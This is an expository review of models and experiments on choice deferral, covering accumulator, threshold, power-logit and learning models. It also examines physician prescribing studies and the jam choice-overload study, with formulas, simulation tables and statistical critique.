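In Bhatia and Mullett's model, a person builds up a preference for each option over time and chooses the first one to reach a threshold. If none reaches it before a time limit, the person defers. The model combines the time limit from a 2009 model by Jessup and colleagues with Bhatia's earlier model of how attention moves between attributes.

Suppose the light laptop scores 7 for portability and 3 for its screen, and the heavy one scores 3 and 7. With the settings that Bhatia and Mullett use, the model works like this:

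1. The person thinks about one attribute, chosen at random. Attributes that the available laptops have a lot of are more likely to come up.
2. Each laptop gains the square root of its score on that attribute. Thinking about portability adds 2.65 to the light laptop's total and 1.73 to the heavy one's.
3. Each total also keeps only 80% of its previous value, and falls by 1% of the rival's previous total. This last part is called inhibition.
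4. If a total reaches 10, the person buys that laptop. If neither has reached 10 by the time limit, also set at 10, they defer.

In symbols, when the person is thinking about attribute *j*, the total for option *i* at time *t* is

*P*ᵢ(*t*) = *d* · *P*ᵢ(*t* − 1) − *l* · Σ *P*ₖ(*t* − 1) + *V*ⱼ(*x*ᵢⱼ) + ε

where *d* is 0.8, *l* is 0.01, the sum covers the rival options, *V* is the square root of the score and ε is a little random noise.

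Someone who thinks about portability and then about the screen has totals of about 3.8 for the light laptop and 4.0 for the heavy one. If their attention keeps alternating, the totals stay close together and level off just above 10, because the person forgets old thoughts about as fast as new ones arrive. They usually need a run of thoughts that favour one laptop to choose before the limit.

Bhatia and Mullett simulated each choice 10,000 times. Translated into laptops, some of their results are:

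| Pair, scored for portability and screen | Deferred |
|---|---|
| Two equally good laptops: (7, 3) and (3, 7) | 85% |
| The same, but both slightly worse: (6.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 6.5) | 97% |
| The same average, but one better: (7.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 6.5) | 77% |
| One dominates the other: (7, 3) and (6.5, 2.5) | 82% |
| One slightly better, neither dominates: (7, 3) and (2.5, 6.5) | 92% |

The model therefore reproduces the findings that people defer less when both options are better, when the options' values differ more but have the same average, and when one option dominates the other. Dominance matters because of attention. When both laptops are strong on portability, the person thinks about portability 61% of the time instead of 50%, which helps the better laptop reach the threshold. The model also reproduces Dhar and Sherman's finding that people defer more when options share their good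 features and differ in their bad ones.

The deferral rates are unrealistically high because the totals level off so close to the threshold. Raising the time limit from 10 to 12 lowers the last two rates in the table to 45% and 56% but hardly changes the gap between them.

Dhar's finding that people defer less when a clearly inferior option replaces one of two good ones is harder to reproduce with the model. If the heavy laptop's scores are cut to a tenth, deferral falls from 85% to 81%, but if it is only slightly worse, deferral rises to 92% (last row). A slightly worse rival inhibits the light laptop almost as much as an equal one does, but is less likely to reach the threshold itself. Without inhibition, even the very poor rival leads to more deferral than the equal one (77% compared with 71%).

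These simulations compare pairs with other pairs. Applying the same formula to the light laptop alone gives a deferral rate of about 76%, so adding the equally good heavy one raises deferral by about 9 points. Adding the dominated laptop also raises deferral, by about 6 points, but an inferior option lowered it in the CD player study and in Dhar's experiments. Inhibition causes both increases. Without it, adding the heavy laptop would lower deferral to 71%, because a second laptop gives the person a second chance to reach the threshold in time.

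The model also predicts that allowing people to defer will change which options they choose. In the model, a laptop that scores 5 on both attributes is chosen 37% of the time over one that scores 10 and 0 when people must choose, but never when they can defer. The lopsided laptop can reach the threshold early if attention happens to stay on its better attribute, while the balanced one needs more time. This prediction matches a finding that Dhar and Simonson reported in 2003, but Evangelidis's replications had mixed results, so it is less clear that a good model should reproduce it.

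### How long people take to defer

Bhatia and Mullett tested the time limit in an experiment with 58 people. Participants rated 100 popular films and then saw each of 100 pairs of films twice, once when they had to choose and once when they could press a third key if they couldn't decide. They deferred 23% of the time.

| Response | Average time |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, for pairs the person deferred when allowed to | 2.58 seconds |
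| Forced choice, for the other pairs | 1.87 seconds |
| Forced choice, all pairs | 2.01 seconds |
| Choosing a film when deferral was allowed | 1.52 seconds |
| Deferring | 1.73 seconds |

All of this fits a model in which people defer when they haven't chosen within a time limit. They should defer on the pairs of options that would take them longest to decide between. Their choices should be faster when they can defer, because the limit cuts off the slow ones, and deferring should take longer than choosing.

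Other explanations also predict some of these results. If people simply avoid hard pairs, the choices they do make will be faster on average. But leaving out the deferred pairs only reduces the average forced-choice time from 2.01 to 1.87 seconds, and people who could defer took an average of 1.52 seconds to choose. A time limit can account for the remaining difference because it also cuts off slow attempts at easy pairs. People may also have been less careful when they didn't have to choose.

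Bhatia and Mullett then fitted a simplified version of the model to the 49 people who had deferred more than once. Its predicted deferral rates correlated at 0.89 with the actual rates. For 68% of these people, it did better than a model in which deferral is unrelated to decision time, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. That alternative model is quite weak, though, since most explanations of deferral imply some connection with decision time.

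The limit could be a deadline that people set themselves, or it could come from random distraction, as when someone choosing a film stops because a message arrives on their phone. Bhatia and Mullett point out that the mathematics would be the same in both cases.

*Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral* (Su, Leng and Shenhav) gives stronger evidence against the time-limit model. If the limit varies between choices, people should be slower to defer poor sets of products than good ones. This is because they usually choose from a good set before a late limit arrives, so most deferrals of good sets come from early limits, while late limits also cause deferrals of poor sets. But the 17 participants who deferred most often were faster to defer poor sets than good ones.

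Su and colleagues propose instead that people judge the set as a whole and defer when its value falls below a personal standard. A set far below the standard is easy to judge, so people defer quickly. When the task was to remove the product they liked least, people deferred on the good sets instead of the poor ones, so the standard seems to depend on their goal. Oberbauer and colleagues are using eye-tracking to test the two explanations. They are checking whether the way people look at products when they can defer is closer to how they look when choosing a product or when rating the whole set.

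### Two thresholds

Both explanations could be right. White, Hoffrage and Reisen (2015), in *Choice deferral can arise from absolute evaluations or relative comparisons*, propose that people evaluate options in two stages, each with its own threshold. The idea dates back at least to a conference paper, *Introducing the Two-Stage, Two-Threshold model of choice deferral* (2006). In its simplest form, the rule is:

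1. If the best option isn't good enough, defer.
2. If the best option doesn't beat the next best by enough, defer.
3. Otherwise, choose the best option.

Suppose a shopper will buy a laptop only if it is worth at least 6 to them and at least 1 more than any other laptop on offer. If the only laptop is worth 8, the shopper buys it. If there are two laptops worth 8, the shopper defers because neither is worth more than the other. If one is worth 8 and the other 5, the shopper buys the one worth 8.

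This explains why people defer less when all the options improve and when the gap between them grows. It also predicts that adding an equally good option will make a person who would have bought the first one defer. Adding the option could still reduce deferral among shoppers as a group, because someone who finds the light laptop inadequate may like the heavy one.

But adding an inferior option can't make this shopper readier to buy. The shopper would buy a laptop worth 8 with or without the one worth 5, and wouldn't buy a laptop worth 5.5 in either case. The model needs an extra assumption to explain why the inferior Aiwa reduced waiting. Perhaps people who see only one option compare it with an imagined rival, which is harder to beat than a real but inferior one.

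The second test also has a counterpart in groups. White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues (2011), in *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?*, reanalysed the decisions of 74 groups of three students who could hire one of three job candidates or nobody. Before the discussion, 12% of the students wanted to hire nobody, but 42% of the groups hired nobody. In 33 groups, each member had initially wanted to hire a different candidate, so no candidate had more support than the others, and 12 of these groups hired nobody. These three-way splits were common because the experimenters had given the members different information, so ordinary committees may defer less often.

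### Choosing only a consistent winner

Gerasimou takes a different approach, in which the value of not choosing depends on the menu. In the power logit, the probability of choosing option *a* from menu *A* is

P(*a* | *A*) = (*u*(*a*) / Σ *u*(*b*))ᵖ

where *u* is an option's value, the sum covers every option on the menu, and *p* is at least 1. Whatever probability remains goes to deferral. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary logit with no deferral at all.

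The formula is easiest to understand when *p* is 2. The person compares the options twice, say in the morning and again in the evening, and chooses only if the same one wins both times. With two equally good laptops, each wins half the time, so the two comparisons agree half the time and the person defers in the other half. For other menus, the formula gives:

| On offer, with values | Deferred if *p* = 2 | Deferred if *p* = 1.5 |
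|---|---|---|
| One option | 0% | 0% |
| Two equal options | 50% | 29% |
| One good and one half as good (10 and 5) | 44% | 26% |
| One good and one very poor (10 and 0.1) | 2% | 1% |

For two equal options the rate is 1 − 2¹⁻ᵖ, the highest the model allows for any pair. Adding options to the menu can raise or lower deferral. Gerasimou starts with the good and very poor options and adds one worth 9.9, which raises deferral from 2% to about 50% when *p* is 2. Then adding an option worth 100 lowers it to 29%, because that option usually wins both comparisons.

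Gerasimou assumes that every option in the model is attractive enough to choose on its own, and accepts that this is sometimes false. For example, a quarter of the students turned down the Zebra pen when it was the only prize. Doubling every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the power logit can't explain why people defer less when both options are better.

A more general version avoids these problems by adding a separate term, *D*, for the difficulty of choosing from a menu. The share of people who defer is then *D* / (*U* + *D*), where *U* is the total value of the options. An added option increases deferral only if it raises *D* by a larger percentage than it raises *U*.

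The CD player study shows how strict this condition is. If the Sony is worth 1, *D* must be about 0.52 for 34% of people to wait when it is on sale alone. Adding the better Aiwa, which sold equally well, doubles *U* to 2, so *D* must more than triple to about 1.70 for 46% to wait. With the inferior Aiwa instead, *D* must fall to about 0.32, assuming hardly anyone buys that machine. The general formula allows *D* to fall, but this conflicts with the natural assumption that a longer menu is at least as difficult as a shorter one.

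Gerasimou also fitted the power logit to the film choices that Bhatia and Mullett collected. The average estimate of *p* was 1.51. The main alternative was an ordinary logit with a fixed value for deferral, under which adding a film can never increase deferral. After a penalty for extra parameters, the ordinary logit fit best for 60 of the 100 pairs, and the power logit or its *p* = 2 version for 34. When Gerasimou predicted choices for each pair from the other 99, the ordinary logit did better on 68 pairs and the power logit on 17.

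The power logit did better on another measure: when fitted to each pair separately, it correctly predicted 41.6% of individual choices, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary logit. It also came closer to matching the ordinary logit on pairs with high ratings. This makes sense if people defer poor films because they don't want to watch them and good films because they can't decide. None of the choices offered only one film, so the data can't show whether adding a second would increase deferral.

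### Learning about the market from the options on offer

Weitzman's search rule assumes that shoppers learn nothing from the available options about the ones they haven't seen. If shoppers do learn this way, a second good laptop can be a reason to keep looking.

Suppose a shopper thinks the market is equally likely to be rich, with 80% of laptops good, or poor, with 20% good. After seeing two good laptops, the probability that it is rich is

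0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Laptops seen | Chance that the market is rich | Chance that the next laptop is good |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 80% | 68% |
| Two good | 94% | 76% |
| One good and one poor | 50% | 50% |

If finding another good laptop would improve a shopper's choice by 1 on average, a shopper with a search cost of 0.7 will buy after seeing one good laptop but keep looking after seeing two. A shopper with a search cost of 0.6 will keep looking after seeing one good laptop, but will buy it if they also see a poor one.

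So a perfectly rational shopper could defer more often when the added option is good and less often when it is inferior, which matches both main results. The other three models need extra assumptions to explain why an inferior option reduces deferral.

This explanation could account for the results of the CD player study, the apartment studies and Dhar's study 1, because participants didn't know what else they might find. The gamble and pen studies largely rule it out. Dhar's studies 2 and 4 to 7 also largely rule it out, because everyone in study 2 had a list of the products on sale, and studies 4 to 7 compared people who saw the same products.

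People also defer when there is nothing new to find. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues observed this when people chose between headsets, even though deferring cost money. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the 45 people who deferred at least once did so on about 20% of sets, knowing that they would have to choose from the same sets later. So learning about the market isn't the only reason people defer, but neither experiment tested whether people defer more when a second option is added to a single good one.

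### Fitting models to each person

People may also differ in why they can't decide. McElfresh and colleagues examined this with their choices between kidney patients, in which participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. Each model gives a score to every response, and a response with a higher score is more likely. In the closeness model, the score for choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*), and the score for flipping a coin is a constant, λ. The probability of flipping a coin is then

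e^λ / (e^λ + e^(*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)) + e^(*u*(*j*) − *u*(*i*)))

If λ is 1, this is 58% when the patients are equally deserving and 27% when their values differ by 2. The other models calculate the scores differently. In the conflict model, for example, the score for choosing a patient depends on the feature where that patient compares worst with the other.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20. The last column of the table shows roughly what probability each model assigned to a typical person's actual test answers. Guessing among the three responses would give 33%.

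| When the model predicts a coin flip | People it fitted best | Probability given to actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 | 43% |
| Both patients are deserving | 22 | 44% |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 | 41% |
| Neither patient is deserving | 8 | 41% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% |
| Random responses | 1 | 33% |
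| Neural network | 30 | 32% |

The neural network gave about 96% probability to the answers it had trained on, so it had mostly memorized them. The other models performed too similarly to identify one general cause. With only 20 test answers per person, some people's best model probably scored highest by luck. That may explain the puzzling result that 11 people seem to have flipped a coin when one patient was much more deserving.

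An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that people who flip a coin aren't always indifferent. Sixty people each made 15 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. They had to choose, and they picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. Another 62 people made the same choices but could also flip a coin. They chose the more popular patient 581 times and the other patient 74 times, and flipped a coin 275 times. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the second group would have chosen the more popular patient in about 71% of the coin-flip cases if forced to choose. So in many of those cases they probably leaned towards one patient but preferred not to decide.

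### If an equal option makes little difference

The four explanations of deferral make different predictions about adding an option to a single good one:

| Model | Add an equally good option | Add an inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit, with the published settings | Rises from about 76% to 85% | Rises to about 82% |
| Two thresholds | Rises, unless the new option wins enough buyers | No change if clearly inferior |
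| Power logit, with *p* = 2 | Rises from 0% to 50% | Rises, but only to 2% if very poor |
| Learning from the menu | Rises if it suggests a rich market | Falls if it suggests a poor market |

The replications in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* suggest that adding an equally good option usually has a weak effect or none. This would count most strongly against the power logit, in which a weak effect means that *p* is close to 1 and people hardly ever defer between any two options. In the film experiment, however, people deferred 23% of the time. The more general version could still fit these results if adding an option raises difficulty and total value by about the same percentage.

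The time-limit model can fit a weak effect by assuming less inhibition. But without any inhibition, it no longer explains why people defer more when choosing between two good options than between a good one and a very poor one. The film experiment would still support a time limit, because the model's predictions about decision times don't depend on inhibition.

The two-threshold model could also still be correct. People may need only a small advantage before they choose, or the buyers who prefer the new option may offset those who can no longer decide. An experimenter could tell these possibilities apart by first asking people to rate each laptop, then looking only at those who find both good enough and rate them equally. If these people don't defer more when they see both laptops than when they see one, the second threshold has little to do with deferral.

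Models in which people learn about the market from the menu predict a weak effect when people already know the market. A shopper who has compared fifty laptops online learns almost nothing from seeing a second good one in a shop. This might explain why an effect reported in 1992 would be hard to find thirty years later, but it can't explain why Dhar's students deferred more when they already had a list of everything on sale.

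## Studies of physicians and legislators

Most of the experiments so far used students or paid online participants, who chose between things that many of them would never buy. Physicians choose between treatments every day and may have to defend their choices. Their experience could protect them from decision conflict, or the need to justify a prescription could make it worse. In three studies, physicians were asked about nearly the same patient, who had a painful arthritic hip, and each study got a different result.

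### One drug or two

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed written scenarios to physicians and politicians to test whether experts share a bias that psychologists had found in college students. Donald Redelmeier, a physician, had a practical reason to ask. He points out in the Stanford University News Service press release *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* that doctors could choose from 13 medicines for Parkinson's disease and 91 for high blood pressure.

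The hip scenario went to members of the Ontario College of Family Physicians, and 287 replied (77%). The patient was going to see a surgeon in any case, and the physicians had to decide whether to start a new drug as well. Half had only one drug available, while the rest could start either of two similar drugs.

When one drug was available, 72% of physicians prescribed it, but when two were available, only 53% prescribed either. The share leaving the treatment as it was therefore rose from 28% to 47%. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that 19-point rise is about 8 to 30 points. The rise is smaller than the 28-point rise in the pen study but more precisely estimated, and both violate regularity.

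The referral may have made it easy to put off prescribing a drug, since a specialist would soon see the patient and could choose one. Both groups were referring the patient, so the referral alone can't explain the difference between them. But it gave physicians who felt torn between two drugs an easy way to avoid choosing between them.

### Which patient goes first, and which hospital closes

Redelmeier and Shafir gave 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons a different problem. Operating rooms were in short supply, and the physicians had to decide which patient should have carotid artery surgery first. Half of them chose between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies. The others chose among these two patients and a second woman in her early fifties, who was very similar to the first. According to Shafir, 38% put the man first when there was one woman, and 58% did so when there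 were two.

Respondents could not defer here, because they had to choose someone to go first. But the result violates regularity, since adding the second woman increased the share choosing the man. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* classes one of the 1995 findings as a similarity effect, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles. But the women's combined share fell to 42%, whereas a pure similarity effect would have left the man at 38% and split the other 62% between the two women.

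Redelmeier and Shafir argue that the physicians found it hard to rank the two women and so turned to the patient who stood out. The reason could also be moral, even if the choice wasn't difficult. A physician who thinks it wrong to favour one of two equal patients can put the man first and make both women wait.

Redelmeier suggests that doctors check a decision by naming their second choice and comparing it directly with the first. That would be a good test of the two explanations. A physician who chose the man only because the women were hard to rank might switch after comparing him with just one of them, but a physician who objected to ranking equals would not.

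The third group was 41 members of Ontario's provincial parliament, who had to decide whether to close a hospital. Those who could close either of two hospitals were more likely to keep both open than those considering only one were to keep it open. This is weak evidence because only 32% of the legislators asked had replied, and with about 20 in each condition, a difference has to reach roughly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant.

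Redelmeier thought the result might help explain why health care reform had failed in the US Congress the year before, when several proposals were competing. But competing proposals can also fail when no legislator is undecided. If a third of legislators firmly support only one bill, another third firmly support only a second bill, and the rest oppose both, neither bill gets a majority.

Redelmeier and Shafir described the psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions". They thought this was partly because doctors can ask colleagues and read the literature before choosing.

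### The same patient in Indiana

For *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) mailed a version of the hip scenario to 314 primary and emergency care physicians affiliated with the Indiana University Medical Center, and 192 replied. Among those offered one drug, 54.5% prescribed it; among those offered two, 56.0% prescribed one of them. Roswarski's doctoral dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, describes the same comparison with 190 physicians. This is probably the same survey, so it shouldn't count as another replication.

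The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 16. This excludes the 19-point fall in Ontario but not a fall of 10 points, so the study is better evidence against an effect as large as the original than against any effect at all.

Roswarski and Murray then divided the physicians by whether they supervised medical students:

| Physicians | Deferred with one drug | Deferred with two drugs |
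|---|---|---|
| Supervised students | 49.3% | 37% |
| Did not supervise students | 33.3% | 63% |

Physicians who didn't supervise students showed the same bias as those in Ontario, but more strongly. Roswarski and Murray suggest that physicians learn from supervising students, and that this protects them from the bias. Their suggestion is plausible on Tversky and Shafir's account, in which people defer when they lack a good reason to choose, because physicians who explain prescriptions to students every week get a lot of practice at finding reasons.

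The numbers are small, however. The published percentages and p-values fit a sample in which only 48 physicians didn't supervise students. Among those 48, 7 of the 21 offered one drug would have deferred, compared with 17 of the 27 offered two. If one of those 17 had prescribed a drug, the difference would no longer be significant.

The contrast between physicians who teach and those who don't is harder to dismiss. Adding the second drug changed deferral by 30 points among those who don't teach and by 12 points in the opposite direction among those who do. On those reconstructed numbers, chance would produce a contrast that large in only about one in a hundred studies. But Roswarski and Murray also examined experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education. With five factors, the chance that at least one would show such a contrast is closer to one in twenty. Physicians were also not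 randomly assigned to teach, so those who do may differ in other ways.

### One suggestion or several

The largest test of the hip scenario is in the trial by Altinger and colleagues, who recruited 402 primary care physicians from 46 US states through an online survey company in May 2024. Each physician read two scenarios and decided whether to keep the existing plan or choose a suggested alternative. The survey software randomly assigned 200 physicians to see one alternative in each scenario and 202 to see two or more.

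One scenario updated the hip problem. The existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to do that and also start an NSAID, a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. In the other scenario, a patient with back pain had asked for another three days of the opioid oxycodone. When the physician started to order it, an alert suggested considering an NSAID instead.

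Altinger and colleagues tried to vary only the number of options. They used NSAIDs with similar risks and benefits and drew each physician's options at random from a longer list. They told the physicians to assume that costs were equal and that there was no single right answer.

Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they had one suggestion and 62.1% when they had two or more. So where the physicians in Ontario had retreated to the existing plan, these ones moved away from it. The effect was larger for the opioid, and having more than two suggestions made little difference:

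| Scenario | Suggested alternatives | Chose an alternative | If physicians picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 1 | 57.5% | 50% |
| Hip pain | 2 | 67.8% | 67% |
| Back pain | 1 | 30.5% | 50% |
| Back pain | 2 | 55.2% | 67% |
| Back pain | 3 | 58.8% | 75% |
| Back pain | 4 | 55.2% | 80% |

Altinger and colleagues express the effect as an odds ratio. With one suggestion, physicians chose the alternative 176 times and kept the plan 224 times, for odds of 0.79. With more suggestions, the counts were 251 and 153, for odds of 1.64, which is 2.09 times as high. The trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 3.30. The adjustment is meant to account for each physician making two decisions.

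That interval is oddly wide. Without the adjustment it runs from 1.58 to 2.77, and even if each physician's two decisions carried no more information than one, it would widen only to about 1.40 to 3.11. The adjusted figure of 1.90 probably measures how much stronger the effect was for back pain than for hip pain, rather than the overall effect. The odds ratio was 2.95 in the back pain scenario and 1.56 in the hip scenario, a ratio of 1.89, and the statistical model included a term for this comparison. If so, the evidence for the overall effect is stronger than the published interval suggests.

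### Could the physicians have picked at random?

When participants click at random, adding a second option appears to help them choose. The hip results are uncomfortably close to the table's figures for random clicking.

Altinger and colleagues reply that they removed physicians who answered too fast or failed attention checks, and that the share choosing an alternative didn't keep rising beyond two suggestions. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because physicians choosing at random would pick an alternative only 13 percentage points more often with four suggestions than with two, and with 67 physicians in each of those groups, the confidence interval for the change extends about 17 points either way.

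The levels are much better evidence. Only 30.5% chose a single NSAID in place of oxycodone, and only 55.2% chose one of four, far below the 50% and 80% expected from random clicking. A mixture of careful physicians and random clickers doesn't explain the back pain results either. If the careful physicians ignored the number of drugs, going from one suggestion to two could raise the total by at most 17 points, even if everyone clicked at random, but it rose by 25.

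For hip pain, random clicking could explain the whole 10-point rise only if about 62% of the physicians did it. That seems far too many for a sample that had passed attention checks, but a smaller share could explain part of the rise. If a fifth clicked at random, for example, they would add about 3 points. The confidence interval for the rise already extends down to about 1 point, so this scenario provides fairly weak evidence that a second drug helps.

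### A jump and then nothing

An increase in choosing is compatible with regularity, but the trial's results for back pain are still hard to explain with fixed preferences.

Suppose 30.5% of physicians would accept any given NSAID in place of the opioid. If physicians regard NSAIDs as much the same, mostly the same physicians would accept each one, and a second drug should add few new takers. Two drugs would reach 55% only if physicians' opinions of one were roughly unrelated to their opinions of the other, since two independent chances of 30.5% give 52%. On that assumption, three drugs should give 66% and four should give 77%. The jump from one drug to two therefore makes sense only if physicians see the drugs as quite different, but the lack of any clear rise after that would require them to see the drugs as nearly the same.

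The result seems to have depended on whether there was one suggestion or several. Single-option aversion would produce this pattern, because a physician who sees only one NSAID may wonder about the others, and seeing a second is enough to settle the doubt.

Altinger and colleagues suggest instead that physicians may simplify the decision by sorting the treatments into NSAIDs and everything else. This explains why a third and fourth drug changed little, because the physician was in effect choosing between an opioid and an NSAID. But if grouping were the whole explanation, a second drug would also have changed little. Altinger and colleagues also raise the idea needed to fill this gap, that a list containing several NSAIDs conveys a recommendation. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which primary care physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive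 treatment when the list put the aggressive treatments together on a single line and gave each preferred treatment its own line.

An implied recommendation would also fit the larger effect for back pain, where the suggestions came from an alert. One suggested drug could be a quirk of the software, whereas two look more like a policy of avoiding opioids. A simple test would be to suggest one NSAID and add a sentence saying that several others would also be appropriate. The sentence should work about as well as the extra drugs if physicians respond to the recommendation, but less well if they want something to compare the drug with.

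The 1995 surgical scenario shows that the number of similar options doesn't always have this effect. Adding a second younger woman to a choice between a younger woman and an older man lowered the women's combined share. But being on a waiting list isn't a recommendation, so physicians had no reason to take the second woman's inclusion as advice.

### A hard case for closeness

In both scenarios, physicians with two matched NSAIDs fell back on the existing plan less often than physicians with one. On a simple reading of Dhar's account, they should have done so more often. Dhar argues that people put off a choice when the options are close in attractiveness, and Altinger and colleagues had deliberately made the two NSAIDs as close as they could.

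Dhar could reply that these physicians were indifferent between the drugs, not undecided. The drugs were close in value, but the physicians may have had little preference uncertainty, partly because they had been told that there was no single right answer and so couldn't choose the wrong NSAID.

This reply is reasonable and fits Dhar's finding that practice at pricing features made students more willing to choose between close products. But it narrows the account considerably. If two options can be almost equal without causing deferral, knowing that they are almost equal isn't enough to predict what people will do. A researcher would have to measure how sure people are of their preferences before they choose, and none of the three studies of physicians reports such a measure.

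### Uneven groups and imaginary patients

The two groups in the 2025 trial differed more than would be expected from random assignment. Women made up 58% of the physicians with one suggestion and 41% of those with several. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand. The exclusions probably don't explain it, because Altinger and colleagues removed almost the same number from each group, 25 and 24. Even if all 25 had been men and all 24 had been women, the groups would still have differed by a few percentage points before the exclusions.

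Gender can't explain the main result. If every man had chosen an alternative and no woman had, the gender imbalance between the groups would have produced a difference of about 17 points, slightly less than the 18 observed in the trial. Any realistic difference between men and women would have produced far less. Teaching time also differed between the groups, but it probably doesn't explain the result either. Of the physicians with several suggestions, 34% spent five hours a week or less instructing students, compared with 24% of the others. If Roswarski and Murray are right about supervision, teaching less should have made the group with several suggestions more likely to keep the existing plan.

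More worryingly, whatever upset the gender balance may also have upset the balance of something nobody measured. The adjusted odds ratio doesn't correct for any of these characteristics. ANZCTR's *Effect of Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives on Decision-Making in Primary Care Physicians* (2025), an entry in the trial registry for Australia and New Zealand, states that researchers can request the individual data, so they could check whether the effect holds separately among men and women, and among physicians who teach a lot or a little. The entry dates from September 2025, more than a year after the physicians answered, but it lists a separate preregistration.

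All three studies also used written cases. A physician treating a real patient can ask which drugs have upset the patient's stomach before, and will hear if the new one does too. Real alerts also interrupt busy people, who may dismiss a list of four drugs as quickly as a list of one. Altinger and colleagues acknowledge that an online study can't reproduce the complexity of clinical practice and call for trials in clinics.

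The trial shows that more suggestions made physicians more likely to switch. It doesn't show that the switches were improvements, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that keeping the plan and choosing an alternative were both reasonable. Their conclusion that offering only one alternative may lead to worse decisions therefore goes beyond their evidence.

### What changed between Ontario and the online trial

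Altinger and colleagues misreport the 1995 result that they set out to test. Their discussion has 47% of the Ontario physicians choosing a drug when there was one and 28% when there were two. In Redelmeier and Shafir's abstract the figures are 72% and 53%, and 47% and 28% are the shares who did not prescribe with two drugs and with one. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, a blog post by one of the trial's own investigators, quotes the correct figures. The slip leaves the 19-point fall intact, but it hides how popular the single drug was in Ontario:

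| Study and scenario | Prescribed with one drug | Prescribed with two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, hip pain | 72% | 53% | −19 |
| Altinger and colleagues, hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% | +10 |
| Roswarski and Murray, hip pain | 54.5% | 56.0% | +1.5 |
| Altinger and colleagues, back pain | 30.5% | 55.2% | +25 |

Adding the second drug reduced the share of physicians choosing any drug most where the first drug was most popular, and increased it most where the first was least popular. The experiments with consumer products showed a similar pattern, and the reason may be the same. When most physicians would already prescribe the first drug, a second can persuade few others to prescribe but can make many hesitate. Chance can also produce such a pattern, but it is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the two changes for hip pain, −19 and +10, are about four standard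 errors apart.

Altinger and colleagues suggest that the Ontario result may have occurred because every option in the 1995 scenario included a referral for surgery. The referral can't explain the reversal, because their own hip scenario kept it and still showed a rise. They also describe earlier samples as academic physicians, which fits Indiana better than Ontario, where the sample came from a professional college of family doctors.

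Physicians' experience with the drugs is a better explanation. Altinger and colleagues specified the dose, frequency and route of each NSAID, and they think physicians now know more about the best care for arthritic hips. A physician who is sure that two drugs are interchangeable has little reason to feel torn between them. The instruction that there was no single right answer could have had the same effect by removing the need to justify picking one NSAID over another. In Tversky and Shafir's account, that need leads people to fall back on the status quo.

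An experiment with the hip scenario could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give that instruction to only half the physicians and vary whether most physicians would gladly prescribe the first drug on its own. If the need for a justification matters, adding a second drug should reduce prescribing mainly among physicians who didn't get the instruction. If the popularity of the first drug matters more, adding a second should reduce prescribing mainly when the first is popular, with or without the instruction.

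## Pooled studies and field data on larger menus

In the trial that offered physicians up to four suggested drugs, adding the second drug made a large difference for back pain, and adding the third and fourth made very little. Most research on menu size compares about half a dozen options with two dozen or more, so it doesn't test the effect of adding a second option. Researchers call it choice overload when the larger menu leads to fewer or worse choices. Writers on deferral often treat choice overload and deferral as the same subject. Bhatia and Mullett, for example, cite two reviews of choice overload as reviews of research on deferral.

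Putting off a choice between two options and putting off a choice from a large menu could easily have different causes. A shopper may know two laptops well and still be unable to decide between them, while a shopper facing 24 jams may leave without comparing any because reading that many labels is tedious.

Gerasimou's power logit model treats deferral with two options and deferral with larger menus as the same problem. In the model, a person offered *n* equally good options defers with probability 1 − *n*¹⁻ᵖ. If *p* is 2, that is 50% with two options, 83% with six and 96% with 24. The second option adds 50 percentage points, while going from six options to 24 adds only 13. If the difficulty of picking a winner explains deferral in both cases, most of the increase should come with the first few options. An effect that appears with 24 options but not with two probably has another cause.

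### Six jams or twenty-four

In the best-known study of choice overload, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered either 6 or 24 flavours of jam at a tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop that stocked more than 300 (described in Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003, *How Much Choice is Too Much?*).

| Jams on the table | Passers-by who stopped | Bought jam, of those who stopped | Bought jam, of all passers-by |
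|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 24 | 60% | 3% | 2% |

The last column multiplies the two before it and shows that the smaller display also sold far more jam per passer-by. Comparing sales per passer-by is useful because a big display may attract browsers who were never going to buy anything, which would lower the share of buyers among those who stopped.

The study is less useful as a test of regularity because the researchers varied only the number of jams shoppers could taste, while the selection on sale stayed the same. Everyone who stopped at either table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand.

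The drop is also steeper than the power logit predicts from hesitation alone. If *p* is set so that 30% of people buy from six jams, the model predicts that 12% will buy from 24, but only 3% did. It also predicts that 63% would buy from two, but the study didn't test tables with one or two jams.

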